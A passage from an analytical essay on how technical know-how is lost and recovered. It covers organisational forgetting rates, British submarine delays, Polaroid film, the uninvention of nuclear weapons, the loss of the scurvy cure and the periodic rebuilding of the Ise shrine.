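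The aircraft evidence has critics too. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a study of the L-1011 and the MD-80, a smaller McDonnell Douglas airliner, by the economists Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski. They added three factors that earlier studies had left out: parts shortages, strikes, and grounded aircraft, for which airlines sometimes demanded parts from unfinished planes. With these included, their model closely matched the MD-80's costs without organisational forgetting, and forgetting played a much smaller role in explaining the L-1011's costs.

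Nickelsburg and Pilarski also compared costs before and after strikes, during which managers kept the line going with replacement workers. Costs rose slightly and soon returned to normal. Both had worked on MD-80 costs at McDonnell Douglas, so they knew what happened on the assembly line, but they had no figures for parts shortages at Lockheed and had to use a stand-in. A strike is also a mild test of forgetting, since it is short and the managers who remain can retrain everyone else.

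25% a month is probably much too high, and a few per cent a month is a more reasonable guess for a firm that keeps producing at a reduced rate. But nobody has a forgetting rate that applies to industry in general.

### People who leave and people who get out of practice

The formula doesn't distinguish between a welder who quits and one who gets rusty. A firm that wants to preserve a skill needs to know which is the bigger problem, because it can keep welders from quitting with better pay but can keep them from getting rusty only with practice.

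*Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, a laboratory study, measured rustiness alone. Paid volunteers spent four to eight hours learning to assemble and dismantle a mechanical device and to do a task that required continuous control, as riding a bicycle does. They repeated the tasks up to 114 days later. They had forgotten a considerable amount of the assembly task, which had a fixed series of steps, but may have forgotten almost nothing of the continuous one. The amount they had learned and the time they had been away explained 71% of the variation in how much they forgot. How fast they had learned made no apparent difference. The volunteers were beginners, so the results may not apply to someone with twenty years' experience.

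*On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (Brachet and David, 2011) followed ambulance companies and their individual employees to separate the effects of turnover and fading skills. It found that both mattered, and that turnover had about twice the effect.

The Liberty yards hired and lost workers at a high rate, yet Argote and her colleagues did not find that turnover explained the changes in productivity. Shipbuilders had divided the work into simple, repetitive jobs that a newcomer could learn quickly, and the yards were busy enough for newcomers to learn from the people around them. Ambulance crews, by contrast, have to make more decisions for themselves, so more know-how is lost when a paramedic leaves.

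Layoffs can also do damage beyond the loss of the workers who leave. Under seniority rules, a senior worker whose job disappears may take a junior colleague's job instead of leaving. The firm then loses the junior worker and has the senior one doing unfamiliar work.

### What a two-year stop would do

The difference between 75% and 96% a month compounds over time. The table shows the formulas' results for a firm that produces nothing for 24 months, assuming each doubling of its experience cuts unit cost by 20%.

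| Share of experience kept each month | Experience left after two years | Unit cost on restarting, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (possible in the shipyards, according to Thompson) | 100% | the same |
| 97% | 48% | 1.3 times |
| 96% (Benkard) | 38% | 1.4 times |
| 94% | 23% | 1.6 times |
| 85% | 2% | 3.5 times |
| 75% (Argote and colleagues) | 0.1% | 9 times |

At 96% retention, the experience left after the stop is 0.96^24, or about 0.38 of the original. Cost is proportional to experience raised to the power −0.32, so it rises to about 1.4 times its earlier level. The increase is larger when the learning curve is steeper. If each doubling of experience cuts cost by 30% instead of 20%, a stop multiplies cost by about 1.7 at 96% retention and by about 35 at 75%.

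Even the most pessimistic row describes a restart that is expensive but possible. The formula can't represent a task that nobody is able to do, because experience shrinks by a fixed proportion each month and never reaches zero, which keeps the cost finite.

The formula also breaks down at the extremes. Suppose a yard has experience worth 1,000 ships. At 75% monthly retention, a two-year stop leaves it with experience worth one ship, so its next ship would cost about nine times as much as before the stop, or as much as its first. That is at least possible. But a yard that started with experience worth 100 ships would be left with a tenth of a ship's worth, and the formula would make its next ship about twice as expensive as its first. This makes little sense, since the yard still has its drawings and some of its staff.

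A deeper problem is that the formula treats know-how as a uniform stock. Its single number for experience doesn't distinguish missing knowledge that slows the work down from missing knowledge that stops it. If 38% of Fogbank's know-how had survived, the formula would predict good Fogbank at 1.4 times the price, but the engineers would have made bad Fogbank until they found out about the impurity.

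The estimates also come from firms that were still producing. Lockheed slowed down in the 1970s but kept its line open, so it always had people who had recently built an L-1011. Its forgetting rate may not hold after a complete stop, because that is often when a firm breaks up the team, scraps the tools and cancels its orders with suppliers, as happened with the Saturn V.

### British submarines after the Cold War

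Britain builds its nuclear submarines at one shipyard, in Barrow-in-Furness in north-west England. After the Cold War the navy needed fewer of them, and employment at the yard fell from about 14,500 in 1990 to under 6,000 by 1995. The yard launched its last Trafalgar-class attack submarine in 1991 and the last of four larger Vanguard-class missile submarines in 1998. It began work on HMS Astute, the first of a new class of attack submarine, in 2001.

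The gap in construction was therefore only a few years, but the gap in design was much longer. The yard had not taken a new submarine from first drawings to production since the Vanguard class in the 1980s, and many of the people who had done that work had left. The Ministry of Defence had also passed much of the responsibility for the design to the contractor and cut its own submarine staff, which left it with fewer people who could have recognised early that the work was going wrong.

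By late 2009 the first three boats were 57 months late and £1.35 billion, or 53%, over budget, according to the House of Commons Defence Committee. Astute entered service in 2010 instead of 2005. The overrun falls between the formula's results for stops of two and three years at 96% retention. This doesn't confirm the formula, because the overrun is measured against the budget, which may have been unrealistic, and the formula's increase is measured against the cost before the stop.

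Britain recovered with American help. In 2003 the ministry and BAE Systems, which by then owned the yard, renegotiated the contract, and the ministry brought in Electric Boat, the Connecticut company that builds submarines for the US Navy. Electric Boat sent experienced staff to Barrow, and one of them took charge of the project. They helped the British designers with the three-dimensional design software that had delayed the drawings. They also introduced better building methods, such as standing hull sections on end so that workers could lower heavy equipment in from above.

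Visitors with current experience had also passed on the know-how for the TEA laser and the sapphire measurement. But the help with submarines depended on an unusually close alliance. Few countries build nuclear submarines, and none would share such details freely.

In a 2011 study for the research organisation RAND, John Schank and his colleagues blamed the delay not only on the lack of orders but also on the new software, the ministry's hands-off approach and a contract that fixed the price before anyone understood the design. An experienced team could have struggled with all of these, but it would probably have foreseen the problems and might have refused the price.

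The Astute case was therefore a costly lapse in one organisation while another still had the skill. The yard never entirely lost the ability to build submarines, because it was still building Vengeance, the last of the Vanguard class, when it won the Astute contract in 1997. The United States, which faced a similar drop in orders after the Cold War, decided in 1993 to build a third submarine of the expensive Seawolf class, partly to keep Electric Boat working until the next design was ready.

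### Polaroid film

Polaroid announced in 2008 that it would stop making instant film, after most photographers had switched to digital cameras. The Austrian entrepreneur Florian Kaps and André Bosman, who had managed production at Polaroid's last film factory, in Enschede in the Netherlands, decided to keep the factory going. Their company, the Impossible Project, bought the machinery for about $3 million and hired some of the experienced staff.

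They were in a far better position than the people who had to make Fogbank again, because they had the original machines and people who had been running them only months earlier. But they lacked the ingredients. Polaroid had already closed the American plants that made the light-sensitive negative and some of the chemicals, and had been running the Dutch factory on stockpiles. Outside suppliers had stopped making other materials because Polaroid had been the only large customer for them.

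Replacing one ingredient in instant film affects the rest. Each picture is a sealed packet of thin layers with a small pod of chemical paste along one edge. As the picture leaves the camera, rollers burst the pod and spread the paste between the layers. The paste starts the developing reaction and contains a dark dye that keeps out daylight until the reaction has finished. The dye must then turn clear to show the image. A substitute dye that blocks light well still spoils the picture if it clears too slowly or upsets the other chemicals.

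The company therefore had to develop what was effectively a new film. Its first black-and-white film went on sale in March 2010, and colour followed later that year. Photographers had to shield each picture from light as it came out, and results varied with the temperature. The film improved over the next decade, and in that time the company's owners bought the Polaroid name. But colour pictures still take ten to fifteen minutes to develop, compared with a few minutes for the original film.

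This was a genuine loss by the four questions, but only of one product. Competent people tried to make film for the old cameras, but they could not match the old standard and needed years of research to come close. Instant photography itself never disappeared, because Fujifilm kept selling its own instant film for different cameras.

The staff at Enschede could presumably have made the old film in 2009 if they had been given the old chemicals, so forgetting had little to do with the failure. Most of the lost know-how had been in the plants that made the ingredients, which closed because too little instant film was being sold. A fall in demand for one product can therefore end skills at the firms that supply its ingredients. A company would miss this loss if it checked only whether its own staff remembered the process.

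### How a temporary fall in demand can have permanent effects

The economists Shekhar Aiyar, Carl-Johan Dalgaard and Omer Moav gave a general account of this kind of loss in *Technological Progress and Regress in Pre-industrial Times* (2008). They wanted to explain why pre-industrial societies sometimes went backwards technically, and why a disaster that lasted a few years could set them back for much longer.

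Their argument has three steps. First, specialised techniques pay only when the market is large enough, because each has fixed costs. Second, in a society with few written instructions, people learn a technique by working with somebody who uses it. Third, if a plague or a run of bad harvests shrinks the market, some techniques stop being worth using, and their practitioners turn to other work and don't teach them to the next generation. When the population recovers, these techniques would pay again, but nobody knows them, so somebody has to reinvent them.

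Suppose that a potter's special kiln takes 100 days of work a year to run and saves each household in the valley one day a year. With 160 households, the kiln is worthwhile. An epidemic leaves only 80, so the kiln now takes more work than it saves, and the potter gives it up to farm. Forty years later there are 160 households again, but the potter is dead. The valley is now poorer than before the epidemic, although it has as many people and the same clay.

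Nobody in this example makes a mistake. After the epidemic, keeping the kiln going would take 100 days of work a year and save only 80, so the living would be worse off. Later generations would gain, but they can't pay the potter, and the living have no reason to bear the loss for them. Markets may therefore fail to preserve a skill that will be valuable later.

Henrich's model also links skill to population. In his model, a small group loses difficult skills, even ones every family needs, because it produces too few outstanding people to copy. In the model of Aiyar and his co-authors, even an easy skill is at risk if only a large town can support it. Learners could copy it perfectly, but it would still vanish because nobody has a reason to learn it. Henrich's model, or the epidemic, better explains the loss of the Inughuit kayak, since the hunters never stopped needing it.

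The argument is theoretical and depends heavily on the assumption that only current users hold the knowledge. Books, drawings and retired workers can hold it too, so the argument fits a medieval valley better than a modern company. Rocketdyne could still find more than 300 people with F-1 experience nearly twenty years after the last Saturn V flew. A modern drop in demand has to last longer, or scatter people more thoroughly, before the skill disappears.

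Some societies avoid the problem by creating demand on purpose. At Ise in Japan, builders reconstruct the main shrine buildings every twenty years, whether or not the old ones have worn out. The practice has a religious meaning, but it also lets each generation of carpenters work beside the one before.

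## Nuclear weapons and whether stopping work is enough

The know-how for making Fogbank and the Inughuit kayak was lost unintentionally, but supporters of nuclear disarmament want to end a technology on purpose. Their opponents often reply that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that in one sense they can be. If governments stopped designing and making the weapons for long enough, the designers would die without passing on their tacit knowledge. A later government would still have diagrams, and perhaps old parts, but it would have to reinvent much of the technology.

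They suggested a pause of about two generations, which was a rough guess. They also called the claim "qualified", because a country could still reinvent the weapons, perhaps more easily than the first inventors did.

### The evidence for uninvention

Some of their evidence comes from Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that built the first atomic bombs. The article, reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), describes how badly the laboratory's founders underestimated the work. The first plan, from late 1942, provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries, but by 1945 the technical staff numbered around 3,000. Physicists already understood the principle of the bomb when the laboratory opened in 1943, and many of the hardest problems that remained were in engineering rather than nuclear physics. This shows that knowing the physics was not enough to build the first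 bomb, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to build one again with the records available.

For evidence about later weapons, MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers used computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines but regarded all of them as approximations. They thought a prediction was "pretty good" if the measured force of a test explosion came within 25% of it. They adjusted the programs to fit the results of past tests, and relied on experienced colleagues to judge when to trust the programs. One designer tried to write this judgement down in a secret textbook but gave up.

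A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the job fully. In the late 1980s the United States had only about fifty good designers by one estimate and seventy by another. Factories also depended on designers to judge whether a nick or scratch on a part mattered. Designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each type of weapon.

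The designers had a reason to exaggerate. Many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and claiming that only tests could keep their judgement sound gave them a good argument against it. MacKenzie and Spinardi replied that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. A more serious problem is that most of the people they interviewed had worked only on sophisticated weapons with small margins for error, and a cruder weapon might need much less judgement.

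The remaining evidence is how long other countries took to build their first bomb. The table gives MacKenzie and Spinardi's approximate dates.

| Country | Start of programme | First test or weapon | Years | Help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | none |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | a spy's description and diagram of an American bomb |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | staff who had worked at Los Alamos |
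| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | no known help with the design |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet training and equipment, but little on weapon design |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 | unconfirmed reports |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | unconfirmed reports |

The Soviet and British programmes both set out to copy an American bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for the Soviets, gave them a description of it. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, first asked for seventy people but eventually needed many times that number. He later said that his team still had to do all the same calculations and experiments as the Americans. The British had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory. But none of them had seen every part of the work, and they knew what a finished component should be like without knowing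 how to make it. They eventually changed the design. American officials said that China later gave Pakistan a design that China had already tested, and that Pakistan still needed several years to master it.

These figures are a poor measure of how hard it is to design a bomb. They include the time each country spent producing nuclear material, which usually took far more money and labour. Some governments were also in more of a hurry than others. Every country's first test seems to have succeeded, which MacKenzie and Spinardi admitted was evidence against a strong version of their argument.

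The Livermore case avoids the problem of obtaining nuclear material, because the laboratory could draw on the national supply. When it opened in 1952, its staff could also read the documents at Los Alamos, but the two laboratories got on badly and few of the newcomers had designed a weapon. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed, and the first left the tower that held the bomb standing. A lack of personal teaching may explain the failures, but Livermore had also deliberately tried something Los Alamos had not done, so an experienced team might have failed as well.

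### Knowing that it can be done

Before 1945, the Soviet and German governments were not convinced that an atomic bomb was practical enough to justify a huge programme. After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union turned a modest research project into a national priority. Britain's 1952 test helped persuade the French that a country did not have to be a superpower to build a bomb. The official American history, published in 1945, revealed that more than one approach had worked, so later programmes could safely concentrate on one.

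All of this makes know-how easier to recover, though none of it is know-how itself. A team whose first attempt fails can carry on because it knows that the task is possible. The Western physicists who doubted Moscow's sapphire measurements lacked that assurance. Nuclear weapons designers would still have it after a pause of two generations, since people would remember that the bombs had worked. The same assurance may be one reason the Soviet Union, Britain and China each went from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb in less than the seven years the United States took. MacKenzie and Spinardi also thought that this step might depend less on tacit knowledge.

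Livermore tried to find out how far public information alone could take a newcomer. The Nth Country Experiment, named after the unknown next country to acquire nuclear weapons, began in the spring of 1964 with two recent physics PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, they had to design a credible weapon without using secret information. They could read unclassified reports and get help with calculations. Their supervisors communicated with them only in writing, so that nobody could reveal anything by looking surprised. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The experiment was planned for one year but took three.

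The physicists believed that their final design would work, but it is hard to tell if they were right because most of the report is still secret. *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (Wellerstein, 2012) found nothing in the released text to suggest that anyone else expected the weapon to perform as the physicists predicted. Two Livermore reviewers wrote that confidence in the predicted explosive force seemed "unwarranted". Decades later, Dobson recalled James Frank, a senior weapons designer, telling them that the explosion would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, pointed out that this could mean almost anything from one kiloton upwards.

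Documents that the National Security Archive published in 2025 make it more likely that the experiment succeeded. They show that Frank told government officials it had, and they include a State Department notice that called the design "workable". Neither is an independent check, since Frank edited the experiment's report and the notice was an invitation to a briefing about it.

Even if the design was good, the physicists never had to make anything. They assumed their imaginary country already had explosives plants, workshops and a reactor, with several hundred staff. They were also unusually able. When asked whether any three physicists could have done as well, Frank said no, because the laboratory had chosen people from the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Frank thought stolen blueprints could convey some basic facts about a bomb, but that real understanding was much harder to pass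 on.

The experiment therefore suggests that designing a basic weapon is easier than building one. This weakens the part of the case for uninvention that relies on designers, because a pause in weapons work would not close university physics departments or their libraries. It does not affect the argument about production.

Iraq's experience is a better guide to production. Its programme, which seems to have begun in the mid-1970s, had plenty of money. It bought advanced equipment from companies in several Western countries and collected published research and relevant computer programs. By 1991 it had no bomb and no final practical design. MacKenzie and Spinardi cite an assessment that its great weakness was a lack of skilled people. However, Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, which probably deprived the programme of its planned source of nuclear material, so lack of skill was not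 the only cause of the delay.

Some of the skills a weapons programme needs also exist outside it. People who run civilian reactors know how to handle nuclear materials, and several other industries use specialised explosives. A country that stopped making weapons but kept these industries would lose less know-how than the theory of uninvention implies.

### American weapons since the last explosive test

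The United States has not carried out an explosive nuclear test since 1992. Its laboratories instead maintain old warheads through a programme called stockpile stewardship, in which scientists run computer simulations, re-examine data from past tests and do experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Every year the laboratories have to certify that the weapons are still reliable.

The laboratories went on studying, repairing and refurbishing weapons, so this is not the pause that MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind. It tests the narrower worry that designers may lose their judgement when they can no longer find out whether they were right.

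The anthropologist Laura McNamara, who spent six years at Los Alamos from 1997, met engineers who joked that they were dinosaurs. One senior engineer worried that younger colleagues who had never worked at the test site might be unable to carry out a test. Yet in *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006) she described the weapons programmes as "remarkably healthy". Many of the most experienced people had left, but nobody was openly challenging the credibility of the weapons. She thought tacit knowledge only partly explained this. The staff still belonged to a community that believed its work was vital to the country, and the government was giving it several billion dollars a year.

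McNamara published this account through Sandia, another weapons laboratory. The lack of open challenges also shows only that people remained confident, not that they were right. Explosive tests used to expose bad judgement. Without them, a designer whose judgement has declined may sound as sure as one whose judgement is still good, and a younger colleague has no easy way to tell which to learn from.

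Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studied Livermore, found that the work had become narrower in some ways and harder in others. Younger designers could no longer see a new design of their own explode. Gusterson (2005) describes teams worrying whether a new glue would stop an old weapon from working. But the younger designers had to learn skills their predecessors had needed less, such as how to get useful information from experiments without a nuclear explosion, and how to interpret test records from the 1950s and 1960s using modern physics.

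According to Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Benjamin Sims of Los Alamos and Christopher Henke described stockpile stewardship in 2012 as "sociotechnical repair", the work of holding together a system in crisis. The government invested heavily in the laboratories, which came to rely on modelling and simulation to produce weapons knowledge. On this account, the knowledge erodes unless people keep maintaining and revising it. Stewardship also employs metallurgists, chemists and computing specialists, so the retirement of a few dozen designers might do less damage than the designers' own accounts suggest. But, as with the company of 150 specialities, the loss of any one small group could still stop the work.

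The United States' ability to carry out an explosive nuclear test has clearly weakened. In 1993 the Clinton administration ordered the weapons complex to stay ready to conduct one at two to three years' notice. Staff held exercises, and the test site kept a list of retired experts it could call on. As Ritchie recounts, a 2021 report from Johns Hopkins University concluded that the country would struggle to test that quickly, because the teams had dispersed and much of the equipment was no longer used. Geoffrey Steeves, an air force officer, counted fifteen specialities that a test would require, from drilling to nuclear chemistry, and doubted that the country could still bring them together. John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, said the whole process would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed".

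Official plans were more optimistic. In 2017 the Department of Energy allowed six to ten months for a simple test if the government waived some of its usual rules. Nobody has shown who is right, because the United States has not tried to resume testing. By the third of the four questions, the loss is therefore probable but not proven. In October 2025 President Trump called for nuclear testing to resume, but his energy secretary soon said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

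Testing has been paused for more than 30 years, or about one generation, which is half the pause that MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested. A designer who was 30 in 1992 would be 64 in 2026, so the people who learned from explosive tests are now retiring. The record so far shows that a well-funded community can stay confident and keep working while its founders leave, but we can't tell from it how well people trained entirely by simulation would cope with a problem that no earlier test had covered.

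### Making disarmament hard to reverse

If a pause in testing has done only limited damage to weapons know-how, a government that wanted to disarm for good would have to do more. Nick Ritchie, who studies nuclear politics at the University of York, argues that it would have to take apart everything that keeps a weapons programme going. He groups this into four elements:

- materials, such as warheads, factories and test sites;
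- skills, including tacit knowledge;
- institutions, such as laboratories and military commands;
- meanings, the shared beliefs about what the weapons are for.

Each element supports the others. Politicians who think the weapons keep the country safe fund a laboratory. The funding pays for interesting work, which attracts recruits, and the recruits learn from older staff while maintaining the warheads. If a government scraps the warheads but leaves the laboratory open, the staff can make more. If it closes the laboratory but the public still thinks the weapons are essential, a later government may reopen it while the old staff are still available.

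Ritchie distinguishes weak decline from strong decline. In weak decline, a country stops making something but keeps the means to start again. In strong decline, it has destroyed the equipment and the skilled people have gone, so the parts that remain no longer work together. NASA stopped making the Saturn V while many of its builders were still at work, and the rocket then moved gradually from weak decline towards strong decline.

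His main example is the United States in the 1990s, when a partial decline began even though the government had no plan to disarm. After the Soviet Union collapsed, senior officials paid less attention to nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense downgraded or abolished some of the posts that dealt with them, and a nuclear career became less attractive to military officers. The laboratories had trouble attracting and keeping senior staff. Oak Ridge stopped processing uranium parts in 1994 because of safety violations and did not restart until later in the decade. Congress ordered a series of inquiries into the loss of expertise, and the government spent heavily to repair the system.

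The episode supports Ritchie's claim that a weapons programme does not keep itself going. It also shows that a government can readily reverse the decline if it still wants the weapons. It doesn't show what would happen if a large nuclear power disarmed, because none has. South Africa gave up its weapons, but its programme was small. Ritchie accepts that his account is speculative, and that a state determined to rearm whatever the time and cost would probably succeed. Dismantling the system can make rearmament slower and more expensive, giving other countries more time to notice and respond. A government could go further by giving up civilian nuclear power, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy.

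Changing the meaning of nuclear weapons affects whether people want to rebuild them, not whether they can. Ritchie compares this with slavery and chemical warfare, which Britain would find very difficult to make respectable again.

Some people favor "virtual deterrence", in which countries would give up their nuclear weapons but keep the ability to make them, so that each could still discourage the others from cheating. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes a paper in which Ford warned that a country might find it "terribly hard to re-learn" weapons design after a long absence. Ford allowed that the writer Jonathan Schell might be right that nobody can erase the knowledge of how to make the weapons. Both views can be true if Schell was referring to knowledge recorded in books and Ford to the skills of practitioners.

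The American experience suggests that virtual deterrence would be difficult to sustain, because paying experts mainly preserves the skills they use in their work. The laboratories still have people who can assess and refurbish warheads, since those people do it every day. But the laboratories' ability to carry out an explosive test has deteriorated, even though the government required them to maintain it, paid for exercises and still had a large weapons staff.

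Whether know-how survives a deliberate halt, in AI as in nuclear weapons, therefore depends on what the experts do next. Experts who continue with closely related work can keep teaching newcomers and may be able to restart quickly, while those who move into unrelated jobs get out of practice and have no apprentices. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States feared that Soviet weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad, and helped to set up centres in Moscow and Kyiv that gave them other scientific work. This reduced the risk that the know-how would spread, although the scientists still knew how to make weapons when they changed jobs.

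## What the losses had in common

Six conditions recur in the histories of Fogbank, Damascus steel and other techniques that lapsed: few practitioners, heavy reliance on tacit process knowledge, vanished demand, secrecy, dependence on a particular material or plant, and makers who did not know why the process worked. Of the nine cases in the table, the first five were genuine or probable losses. In the other four, the ability survived, or nobody has shown that it ended. The table omits Stradivari's methods and the Tasmanians' bone tools because too little evidence survives about how they ended.

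| Case | Few practitioners | Tacit process knowledge | Demand vanished | Secrecy | Particular material or plant | Makers did not know why it worked | Ability missing for | Recovered? | Cost of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damascus steel | unclear | yes | partly | unclear | yes | yes | decades, perhaps over 150 years | yes, the pattern | years of experiments |
| Greek fire | yes | probably | no | yes | possibly | unclear | centuries | not the original method | unknown |
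| Fogbank | yes | partly | yes, until 2000 | yes | yes | yes | at least a year | yes | $22 million to fix the process |
| Inughuit kayak | yes | yes | no | no | possibly | no | over 40 years | yes, from newcomers | teaching, but no research |
| Polaroid film | yes | partly | yes | unclear | yes | no | since 2008 | partly | years of research |
| Saturn V | not at first | yes | yes | partly | yes | no | loss not shown | not tried | $315 million for the engine (1992 estimate) |
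| British submarines | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes | no | lapsed at one yard | yes, with American help | part of a £1.35 billion overrun |
| American nuclear tests | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | loss probable, not proven | not tried | unknown |
| Roman concrete | no | partly | mostly | no | partly | yes | mostly not lost | not needed | none |

The number of conditions met is a poor predictor of whether know-how will be lost. The Barrow shipyard met five of the six, at least in part, and still built submarines, while the Inughuit clearly met only two and lost the know-how to build kayaks.

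No single condition is necessary either. The Inughuit stopped making kayaks even though they needed them and had no reason to hide how they made them, so a technique can disappear without secrecy or a fall in demand. They also stopped building tunnels for their snow houses, though they still had the materials, so a shortage of materials isn't necessary. Even a small number of practitioners may not be necessary, since a change of ore could have made the technique fail for every smith who bought it, however many there were.

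A loss counts as genuine, though, only if something is missing from the records. The makers may have left it out because it was tacit, because they wanted to keep it secret, or because they did not know it mattered. Almost by definition, then, every genuine loss involves at least one of these reasons.

### Broken teaching and changed ingredients

The conditions make a technique vulnerable, but it takes an event to end it, often a break in teaching. If only a few people have a skill and their knowledge is mostly tacit, an epidemic or a closure can remove them all before anyone else learns it. Those two conditions are then enough for the skill to be lost, provided that the break outlasts the people who could still teach it. A shorter break causes delay and expense, as it did at Barrow.

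Vanished demand is a common cause of such a break, but it works slowly, as the survival of F-1 expertise into the 1990s shows.

A technique can also fail while many people still practise it, because something it depends on has changed. This can happen whenever a process needs a particular material and its makers don't know which property of that material matters. Once that property changes, the instructions stop working, and training more people to follow them doesn't help. The smiths who made Damascus steel may have lost their pattern this way. Fogbank had both problems, since its makers had dispersed and one of its ingredients had become cleaner. Polaroid's successors knew which ingredients they lacked, so they knew where to start, but they still didn't have the chemicals.

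Not knowing why a process works is harmless as long as nothing changes. Roman builders used concrete for centuries with the wrong explanation of why it worked.

Secrecy seems to do harm mainly after a technique has lapsed, by making it harder to recover, as happened with Greek fire. British and American submarine builders kept their work secret without losing their skills.

The speed of recovery seems to have depended more on what survived than on why the technique was lost. The Inughuit had living teachers and needed no research. The Fogbank team had records and a national laboratory, and needed about a year. Investigators of Damascus steel had old blades but no adequate instructions, and needed far longer. Nobody has recovered the original Greek fire, for which neither a specimen nor a recipe survives. However, effort also varied enormously, because a government agency that has to deliver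 warheads will spend more on a problem than a few curious metallurgists can.

Lost know-how becomes harder to recover as practitioners die, but advances in general science and engineering can make it easier. For example, modern laboratories can routinely measure vanadium, and casting could replace much of the hand-welding in the F-1 engine.

A later method can make recovery unnecessary if users will accept a different way of getting the same result. Accepting a new method was easier for the F-1 than for Fogbank.

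### Scurvy

By most of these standards, the cure for scurvy seemed unlikely to be lost. Scurvy, which is caused by a lack of vitamin C, once killed more sailors on long voyages than anything else. Maciej Cegłowski's blog Idle Words (2010) describes how the Royal Navy brought the disease under control and then lost its protection against it. In 1799 the Navy ordered ships on foreign service to give every man a daily ration of lemon juice after two weeks at sea. Its hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780, but only two from 1806 to 1810.

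Thousands of people knew that citrus juice cured scurvy, and the instructions fitted into a sentence, but nobody knew which ingredient was responsible. James Lind, the Scottish physician who had tested citrus fruit on sailors in 1747, recommended preserving the juice by boiling it down. Heat destroys much of the vitamin C, so later observers saw no benefit from the concentrate, according to the James Lind Library, a website on the history of medical trials.

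In 1860 the Navy began to replace Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes, mainly because it preferred to buy from British plantations. People used "lemon" and "lime" loosely for both fruits. Fresh lime juice was about a quarter as effective against scurvy as fresh lemon juice, but the change looked like an improvement because limes are more acidic and many people believed that the acid prevented scurvy. The Navy's juice had also stood in open tanks and passed through copper pipes, and both air and copper destroy vitamin C. When researchers tested samples on animals in 1918, many gave no protection.

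The failure went unnoticed at first because steamships had shortened most voyages. Scurvy takes up to six months to develop, and few crews now spent that long without fresh food. Then in 1875 George Nares led a naval expedition towards the North Pole. Two men in a sledging party developed scurvy within days of leaving the ship, and half the party was ill within five weeks. Some of the men who had stayed aboard and taken their juice every day fell ill too.

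An expedition to Franz Josef Land in the 1890s added to the confusion. Men who ate fresh polar bear stayed healthy. The ship's crew refused the bear and ate preserved meat. They developed scurvy and two died, even though the doctor, Reginald Koettlitz, watched each man swallow his lime juice. Koettlitz concluded that ptomaines, bacterial poisons in tainted meat, caused the disease and that citrus did not help. His theory was wrong, but it correctly predicted that fresh meat would keep people healthy.

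Koettlitz then went to Antarctica as chief physician on Robert Falcon Scott's expedition of 1901–1904. *Nourishing food, clean air and exercise*, a study of the expedition's medical debates, found that scurvy was discussed far more than frostbite or snow blindness before the ship sailed. The medical staff inspected every tin of meat as it was opened. Scurvy broke out anyway. Fresh seal meat and Koettlitz's home-grown watercress cured it, but for the next sledge journey Scott had seal meat boiled repeatedly to save weight, which destroyed its vitamin C. All three men on that journey developed scurvy.

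By the four questions, Cegłowski is only partly right that the cure "was lost". *The Lime-Juice Ration* (May 1900), a medical article, still quoted a standard textbook that prescribed fresh vegetables or fruit as the only sure remedy, and Koettlitz himself could end an outbreak. People had lost a preserved remedy they could rely on for months and a dependable way to tell which foods would work. The old instructions would have been enough for a crew that took them literally and carried lemons, but by then readers had reason to doubt them and no longer knew that the kind of fruit mattered.

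Recovery depended on luck. In 1907 Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich were studying beriberi, another deficiency disease, when they happened to feed grain to guinea pigs, one of the few animals that need vitamin C in their diet. The guinea pigs developed something very like scurvy, which gave researchers a quick way to test foods. The chemist Albert Szent-Györgyi had isolated vitamin C by 1932.

The case supports the idea that a technique can fail, however many people practise it, if none of them knows what it depends on. Babies in wealthy families similarly developed scurvy when their parents began giving them heated milk. Heating killed dangerous bacteria but also destroyed the vitamin C, much as better cleaning removed an impurity that was useful in making Fogbank.

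The scurvy case also suggests a condition that the table leaves out, which is whether anyone would notice a failure. British ships kept carrying lime juice, and the law required it from 1867, so an inspector would have found nothing wrong. But voyages had become too short for scurvy to develop, so they no longer tested whether the juice prevented it. The designers who maintain American nuclear warheads without explosive tests face a milder version of this problem.

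### The Ise shrine

The rebuilding of the Ise shrine tests the opposite possibility, that regular work can protect an otherwise vulnerable craft. Much of the carpentry knowledge is tacit, and the buildings need particular materials, mainly cypress and thatching reeds. The Encyclopedia of Shinto's *Shikinensengū* dates the first ceremonial rebuilding to 690 and says each one takes eight years and 14,000 pieces of timber.

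More than 2,000 artisans work on each rebuilding cycle, according to National Geographic's *This iconic shrine in Japan is rebuilt every 20 years* (2026). But the sacred treasures and furnishings alone fall into 714 categories, from weaving tools to musical instruments, so some of the crafts may depend on a handful of people.

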